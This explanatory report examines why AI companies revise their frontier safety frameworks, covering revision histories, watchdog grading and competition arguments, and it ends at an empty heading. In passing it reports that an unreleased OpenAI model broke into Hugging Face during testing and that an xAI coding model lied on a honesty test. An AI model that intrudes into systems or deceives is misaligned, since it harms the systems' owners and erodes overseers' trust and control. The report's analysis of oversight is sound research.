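# Why AI Companies Change Their Safety Policies: What Watchdogs and Researchers Conclude

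## Safety frameworks, their main revisions and the people who track them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Such risks include a model helping amateurs build biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, Anthropic eight times, and outside analysts disagree about why.

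### How an if-then rule works

Most frameworks rest on if-then rules. One of OpenAI's makes a convenient example, because a real model triggered it in 2026.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines Critical in cybersecurity as the ability, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the safeguards are not ready, development has to stop until they are.

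On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools and demanded its strictest security for all work on the model. A significant number of Astra jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to better-isolated systems. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

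This example doesn't clearly demonstrate the rule, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down, and some of the halts began right after the break-in.

OpenAI also judges its own compliance with the rule. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Much of the rule's effect therefore depends on how OpenAI interprets the wording and whether it changes it.

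A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are missing. The best-known one is Anthropic's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still pledged "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and Anthropic stopped making that pledge unconditionally only in February 2026. The pledge was perhaps never as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right, in writing, to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

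A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without similar ones. Under the clause in its April 2025 text, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements after another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to do four things in that case:

- confirm that the risk landscape really has changed
- admit publicly that it is making an adjustment
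- check that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

According to Fortune (2025), the clause means OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. How alarming the clause seems depends largely on whether one expects the four conditions to hold under pressure.

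### The Seoul commitments

Publishing a framework became an international expectation at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the rest, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

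METR also compared the contents of the twelve documents and found that nine include conditions for halting a model's release and eight include conditions for halting its development. These counts may be out of date, since Anthropic and Meta both rewrote the relevant passages in 2026. All twelve documents provide for updates, so a revision does not in itself break a promise, and the dispute is about what the companies change and why.

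Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) addresses this law in a separate Frontier Governance Framework and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, combined its safety policy and legal compliance in one document.

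### The revisions that analysts argue about

A revision is any published change to a framework's text, whether it strengthens, weakens or only clarifies the policy. One revision can do more than one of these, as Meta's did in April 2026. The company announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a "more rigorous" version. The old text said that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger, "we will stop development". The matching sentence in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* omits those words and refers only to a table of measures. But Meta also made the trigger easier to meet, changing it from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one.

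Most of the dates come from the companies' own records. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* runs to version 3.4, of July 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the third in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which also has a later note on the fourth. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds detail on the latest security standard. xAI renamed its framework in December (xAI, 2025) and issued another version in June (xAI, 2026).

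ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a stronger set of safeguards that it applies to more dangerous models.

| Date | Framework | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Introduces separate capability thresholds and required safeguards; lengthens the interval between full assessments from three months to six |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
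| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Sets High and Critical as the two thresholds; moves persuasion out of the framework; includes a competitor clause |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Excludes sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 22 September 2025 | Flynn and colleagues, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation; extends safety reviews to some large internal deployments |
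| 30 December 2025 | xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Replaces the Risk Management Framework of August 2025; declares compliance with California's law |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | Separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry; adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.1 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; clarifies that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too |
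| 8 April 2026 | Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Replaces the Frontier AI Framework; adds loss of control as a risk area; introduces published safety reports |
| 17 April 2026 | Frontier Risk, on Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Adds Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones; raises the security standard for misuse risks |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, request outside review of Risk Reports |
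| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Issues a new version that draws on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Redefines the automated research threshold again; narrows the group of staff who see fully unredacted Risk Reports |
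| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Announces a revision to bring safeguards together across training and deployment |

In August, OpenAI used the word "evolve" for the change, which The Next Web called a rewrite. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November, it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

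Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a revision matters. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept the overall pace flat. That addition affects when the strongest precautions apply, even though it came in a decimal-point update. Anthropic (2026) called the 3.1 edits "minor" on its website but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in its changelog.

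Anthropic now keeps its safety goals outside the RSP, in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can change without issuing a new RSP. People who track only the RSP's version number will miss these changes. For example, Anthropic retired one goal as completed on 19 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

### Who keeps track

Trackers are people or organisations outside the companies who record, compare or grade their safety policies. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses the companies' plans for catastrophic risk. Its critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* covers the April 2025 revision. The Midas Project, an American non-profit watchdog, logs changes to company policies, including unannounced ones. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well the companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which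 campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, has reviewers grade the companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first and gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of these frameworks in 2023, so it tracks something it helped to design. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, writes longer policy analyses such as *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

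### Four explanations

The debate over why companies revise their safety frameworks has produced four main explanations, or drivers. The first is that companies loosen their rules because competitors will not wait. The second is commercial timing, such as launch dates and business plans. The third is political pressure, with governments pushing companies towards some rules and away from others. The fourth is new evidence from a company's tests, from an incident, or from trying to follow its own policy.

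The reason a company gives for a revision, its stated rationale, varies from one revision to the next, even within a single company. For the insider exclusion of May 2025, Anthropic argued on technical grounds that the biological and chemical danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for getting past its safeguards than from theft by an employee. For the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) named "a collective action problem", meaning that each company might accept a restraint if all did, but none will accept it alone.

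An attribution is an outside analyst's claim about what caused a revision, and it may contradict the company's explanation. A changelog can establish when a sentence was removed, but an attribution needs further evidence of why.

The right response to a policy change depends on its cause. If a company drops a safeguard because new tests showed the danger to be smaller than it had feared, the obvious response is to ask for the tests and have someone else repeat them. If it dropped the same safeguard because a rival had just released a model without one, better tests would not bring it back, and the remedy would have to bind both companies. A change made to meet a launch date might call for a notice period before new rules take effect, and one made under political pressure is partly a matter to take up with the government. Critics who treat every correction as a retreat also give companies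 a reason to leave bad rules in place.

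## What the trackers measure, and what that can show about motive

Trackers have produced plenty of grades, scores and logs of companies' safety frameworks. Most of these measure things such as how good the text is, whether the company keeps to it, or how one version differs from the last. None includes a test of what caused a revision. But any explanation for a revision has to fit the facts they establish, and some of the people who do the measuring also have views about motive.

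### Grading the documents

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs the broadest tracker. Its Summer 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. FLI staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They chose how to weight the indicators, so a missing audit might lower one reviewer's grade much more than another's. FLI averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

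Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. A company could rewrite its entire framework and change just one of the six grades behind its overall result. That grade also depends on more than the framework's text. The Chinese company Z.ai has published no framework but still received a D- in this area, and FLI attributed its rating largely to Chinese regulation.

FLI also compares each edition with the last, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions. But FLI had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel, so a grade can change even if the company doesn't. The reviewers did complain about weakened pause pledges in their comments. But FLI admits that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which leaves its reviewers poorly placed to work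 out why a company acts as it does.

SaferAI's researchers looked only at the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its peers would have scored only 51%.

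Those scores are very low partly because the criteria are deliberately aspirational. They measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy and doesn't apply to the 2026 rewrite.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) read a single document much more closely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance analysis, a method for studying what an object lets people do and how strongly it pushes them to do it, to sort each provision by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. OpenAI's April 2025 framework prioritised testing for three kinds of risk, which left out 21 of the 24 categories in a catalogue compiled at MIT. It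 also gave the chief executive the final say on safeguards, overseen by a board committee that the chief executive co-led.

Coggins and colleagues' main finding is that the framework demands no risk evaluation at all. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they themselves describe the framework as materially no more than a PDF file. By that definition, hardly any voluntary policy could demand anything. Their finding about the chief executive's powers is more useful because it rests on specific sentences that anyone can look up. Neither finding is about revisions, because the researchers analysed one version without comparing it with its predecessor.

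### Checking conduct against promises

AI Lab Watch gives more weight to what companies do. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while their own scores were 21% and 20%. They attribute the gap to scope, because they counted only commitments in the framework, while other assessments also count things like safety research and the documentation companies publish with each model. Whether Meta appears to lag therefore depends on which rating one uses.

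Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and seems never to have planned to do so for long. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he said he expected a similar project to appear soon. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site's most recent update was on 15 September 2025, so its ratings don't cover any of the 2026 revisions.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had the advantage of studying commitments whose wording did not change. Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, had accepted eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did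 worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, where eleven scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found too little company documentation. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe in public. The study is still useful because it suggests that a company can neglect a promise without changing its wording, which tracking revisions alone would miss. A company that openly weakens its policy may be behaving better than one that keeps a strong policy but ignores it.

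The Midas Project tracks both kinds of failure. Its Seoul Tracker compared sixteen companies' policies with what they had promised at the 2024 summit. The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. The tracker also graded the policies, but its creator called the grades one opinionated take and told readers not to treat them too seriously.

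The organisation's log of policy changes, the Watchtower, also records apparent violations. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws several cases from it:

- OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 but did not apply all the safeguards that the Midas Project thinks this required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the missing safeguards were only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.
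- Google upgraded its Deep Think mode the same month and at first pointed to safety evaluations of an older model. A spokesperson later said the company had run additional ones.
- xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

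Gallagher sees a pattern in which companies weaken or break commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases fit that pattern, but they come from a log of edits and suspected breaches. The log leaves out cases where a company follows an inconvenient rule, as OpenAI at least partly did when it held up work on Astra in August 2026. It can therefore show that companies sometimes weaken or break commitments, but not how often.

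Stein-Perlman had doubts about this approach. When someone suggested a "wall of shame" for companies that backtrack, he replied that it would discourage companies from making specific, checkable commitments. He thought a company that makes several real promises and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none. He worried less about clear violations than about policies so vague that a company could comply with them and still be unsafe.

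If he is right, the trackers may be influencing the policies they track. A policy writer who expects every missed deadline to appear on a dashboard has a good reason to replace "will" with "may". That would make later versions vaguer even if competition, launch dates, politics and evidence stayed the same.

### Coding the revisions themselves

Stelling and colleagues saw some changes because xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind's third version replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function" and let the company consider competitors' risk levels when deciding on deployment. xAI's August 2025 version no longer promised outside testing of its safeguards. It also omitted specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests.

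That last sequence is suggestive, but the researchers mentioned it only in a footnote and drew no conclusion about motive. They noted that a company might loosen a commitment because it had learned the original was badly designed, or might simplify its public text while keeping stricter rules internally. Unless a company publishes a changelog with reasons, they argued, outsiders struggle to tell whether it has adapted its policy or weakened it.

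A much fuller comparison appeared in September 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A commitment here is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered one of six things:

- the commitment's scope
- the threshold or event that triggers it
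- who has to act
- how strongly the wording binds the company
- what the company discloses
- what follows from a result

Zhu did not count rewording as a material change if the commitment kept the same force. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. On the strict measure, a change counts as silent unless the account identifies both the change and its direction. On the lenient measure, a change is not silent if the account at least mentions the type of commitment affected.

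| Revision | Material changes | Share of changes to existing commitments that weaken them | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
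| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 100% | no account | no account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 34 | 63% | no account | no account |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 9 | 25% | no account | no account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 71% | no account | no account |

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. That figure counts changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakening, and without those mixed cases it falls to 70%. It also leaves out 173 entirely new commitments, and including them lowers the share to just under half. Companies have mostly loosened their existing commitments, but they have also added many new ones, so the overall change is less dramatic than the 75% figure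 suggests.

The count also gives every commitment equal weight. Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause pledge was a far bigger step than Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six, and it presumably matters much more to someone trying to explain the revisions.

Companies did not disclose 64% of material changes by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but it gave no hint of 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the revision deleted a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from one of them.

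Companies were also quieter about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies seem about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely, but they more often describe weakenings vaguely.

Zhu wrote the coding rules, had Claude models do much of the classification, and reviewed the disputed cases. No other human coded the texts. To check the coding, Zhu gave a sample of fifty commitments to two other Claude models and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.92 on what had happened to each commitment, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, below the 0.667 that researchers commonly require for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes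 weaken commitments is therefore more reliable than the findings about unannounced changes, although different Claude models may make the same mistakes.

Zhu considers two theories of why companies say less about weakening their policies than about strengthening them. The first is structural secrecy, in which the people who write the changelog don't see changes outside their own area. That would explain gaps in the changelogs, but not why they favour good news. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits decoupling, where an organisation shows outsiders one set of rules and works by another. But Zhu declines to infer intent, because the changelog's writers may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures they have designed. Both theories concern how a company describes a revision and don't explain why the company made it.

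The study also compares revisions before and after California's transparency law took effect on 1 January 2026. Strict silence rose from 60% to 67%, and the weakening share fell from 78% to 72%. Zhu does not claim that the law caused either change, because there were so few revisions in each period.

### Where motive comes in

Claims about motive mostly appear in the commentary that accompanies the measurements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, who said in the index's press release that companies "continue racing" to build superintelligence. He may well be right, but none of the index's 37 indicators measures racing, so the grades aren't additional evidence for his claim.

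Gallagher, too, blames competition for the pressure on safety commitments. Her evidence for this comes from statements by people at Anthropic and an argument about what investors will tolerate. This evidence deserves to be taken seriously, but it does not depend on the Watchtower.

Academic papers can also mix what they measure with claims about motive. Coggins and colleagues suggest in their introduction that voluntary frameworks may be partly an attempt to head off regulation, but their analysis of the text doesn't test this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), by Tony Rost, asserts that competitive pressure "actively erodes commitments" and cites earlier work as support. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) examines OpenAI and Meta and concludes more cautiously that competition might weaken ethical oversight. For OpenAI, it points to rapid commercial growth alongside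 changes to the company's safety research teams. Competition could explain this pattern, but so could investor pressure or an internal dispute.

### What the trackers want

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies, since competition may reward profit over safety. The competition explanation is a premise of the index, so citing the index as evidence for it would be circular. FLI also builds some of its own positions into the scoring. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The panel includes academics and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time.

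Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third in SaferAI's study with 24%. They took their criteria from a risk management framework that three of them had co-written, so a low score partly means that a company's approach differs from SaferAI's. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators to grade frameworks and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although FLI's reviewers did their own scoring. When both organisations mark a framework down, their judgements are therefore only partly independent.

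The Midas Project wants more than the current laws provide. Gallagher argues for minimum standards that companies don't write themselves, independent checks on compliance, and some barrier to weakening commitments. Only broken promises help that case, so generalisations drawn from the Watchtower's entries on wording call for caution, though readers can check the entries themselves against the published frameworks.

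The academic studies have smaller potential conflicts of interest. Jenny Davis, one of the researchers on the affordance study, developed the version of affordance theory it uses. Zhu relied on models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The results show no sign that the models favoured Anthropic, since leaving it out lowers the overall weakening share from 75% to 67%.

### Matching revisions to events

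In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get closer to causes. Normalization of deviance is a process in which an organisation gradually accepts what it once considered unsafe because nothing has gone wrong yet. The idea comes from research on the 1986 Challenger disaster, before which NASA had grown used to damaged seals on shuttle flights. The researchers think AI companies are vulnerable to the same process, but they concede that the revision histories fit honest learning equally well.

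They suggest putting the revisions on a timeline. Changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events if standards are drifting. They also expect drift to make the language more permissive and entrench clauses about competitors, and learning to qualify or strengthen the capability thresholds. Zhu's study provides much of the coding this test needs but does not match the changes to outside events.

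Zhu's results lean towards drift on the wording part of the test, since most changes loosen commitments and companies repeatedly remove the numbers from their thresholds. But this part of the test doesn't separate motives very well, because a company that finds it cannot measure whether AI progress has doubled has an honest reason to delete the figure.

The timeline can't separate two possible motives for a revision when a rival releases a much stronger model, because the company learns both that it has fallen behind and that a new capability is possible. Major releases now come so often that almost any revision will fall near one by chance, and Zhu found only nineteen labelled revisions across seven companies. A company may also publish a revision months after deciding on it. Barkett and colleagues suggest adding former employees' accounts to the timeline. These may be more informative than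 the dates, especially if they come from people involved in the drafting.

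## The case that competition between developers is the main cause

According to the competition explanation, companies weaken their safety frameworks because safeguards take time to build and rivals keep working in the meantime. A company may have to hold back a model while its engineers develop filters against misuse or protect its computers against theft. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while every model is far below the threshold. Once a model gets close, the company must either fall behind or change the pledge, which it can do because it wrote the pledge itself.

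### The argument in numbers

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that needs better safeguards. Each can hold its model back until the safeguards are ready or proceed without them. The numbers below are made up and represent how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

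A gets one more point by proceeding, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both proceed and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A has publicly pledged to hold back, and would lose 2 points for breaking the pledge because others would trust it less. Proceeding would then earn A only 2 points if B holds back and −1 if B proceeds, so A keeps the pledge in both cases. A pledge can therefore work even against a rival that has made none, as long as the developer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

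But suppose the safeguards for the next generation of models would take years, so that A's payoff for holding back alone drops from 0 to −3. A still keeps its pledge if B holds back, because 3 is better than 2, but breaks it if B proceeds, because −1 is better than −3. A would now like to replace its unconditional pledge with one that applies only when B holds back too, which is roughly what Anthropic did in February 2026.

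### Early predictions

Some of the people who promoted these policies never expected voluntary pledges to be enough. METR predicted this in its 2023 post introducing the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. METR also suggested that companies leave themselves some flexibility in case less cautious developers rushed ahead.

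Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, as Gallagher recounts, that companies "can and will easily" discard their safety policies once they become inconvenient. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and they argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for it will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company that starts out caring mainly about safety has to maximise profit to keep the resources it needs to build leading models.

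Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, so the prediction has held up well. But a company can find a rule inconvenient for many reasons, including a launch date or a flaw in the rule. The prediction's success is good evidence that voluntary pledges are fragile, but weaker evidence that competition causes companies to break them. Hermle and Leicht's mechanism also depends on a company's funders, who might object to a costly delay even if no competitor were close behind.

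Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, generalizes this argument and blames the structure of self-regulation rather than negligent people. Companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, so when a rule puts them at a competitive disadvantage, nobody else can hold them to it. She concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that rules of this kind will converge on the weakest version.

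Both conclusions go a little too far. Anthropic's policy bound only Anthropic, but most of the frameworks METR compared also had conditions for halting development, so several competitors had made similar promises on paper. Zhu also found that companies have added many new commitments while loosening old ones, which would be hard to explain if the rules were simply converging on the weakest version.

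### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the main exhibit for the competition explanation, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI compared it with the previous version in detail. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will delay as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead |
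| Protection against theft by states | Anthropic commits to it for more capable models | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic must make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" for the whole industry and commits itself to a list of safety goals |
| Current ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Anthropic keeps them whatever its competitors do |
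| Reports on risk | Anthropic publishes a report with each new model | Anthropic also publishes an overall Risk Report every three to six months |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No general commitment | Anthropic will try to match them if the cost is similar |

The new policy also sets out safeguards for only one level beyond current capabilities, down from two. Anthropic called the earlier approach "overly rigid". The company kept its compliance officer, the anonymous channel for reporting violations and a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its procedures.

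The Risk Reports are a real addition. They cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if those models pose significantly more risk than its public ones, and Anthropic must explain in them why it decided to go ahead. It can also use them to announce that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even if it proceeds. The safety goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap are weaker, because Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress towards them but does not treat them as hard commitments.

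Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Competition doesn't explain every change in the document. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, which it had been assessing. It gave no reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

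### The reasons Anthropic gave

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the explanation that most openly cited competition. He told TIME that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length other remarks in which Kaplan said that a company that stopped would probably lose its relevance as an innovator. He also denied that the change was a U-turn.

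Anthropic made the same argument in terms of safety in the policy itself. It said that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a stronger claim than saying a pause would be expensive, because it implies that a pause could make the world more dangerous. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

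Anthropic's announcement put less weight on rivals. It named three difficulties that together had made the old policy unworkable:

- tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold
- governments had turned against regulation
- the safeguards for the most capable models were very hard for one company to put in place

For example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own highest standard for protecting models against theft "currently not possible".

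When nobody can yet build a safeguard, a company could in principle wait until somebody can, but waiting puts it at a serious disadvantage if its competitors do not wait too. Competition is therefore part of the third difficulty, even though the example is about engineering. It is also part of the second, because regulation is the obvious way to make every company wait.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, shares some of Kaplan's reasoning. He has argued that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look deluded and alarmist, while other developers would be energized and probably find it easier to raise money and hire. But he doesn't accept that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If such a company would rather race than have everyone stop, its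 payoffs differ from those in the table, and its rivals couldn't persuade it to stop by promising to do the same.

Karnofsky also described the revision as mainly a correction of design flaws, including that the old rules gave staff a reason to play down what models could do. Two senior people at the same company therefore emphasized different causes when explaining the same document. Both may have been sincere, but their difference in emphasis makes Kaplan's remark weaker evidence than it appears in headlines.

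The leaders of other companies have made similar arguments about acting alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All of them said that other well-resourced companies, including those in China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify, and none promised to go first. One would expect this position from companies that would accept a restraint if it applied to everyone, but it is also an easy position to take for a company that thinks the condition will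 never be met.

### How outside analysts read the change

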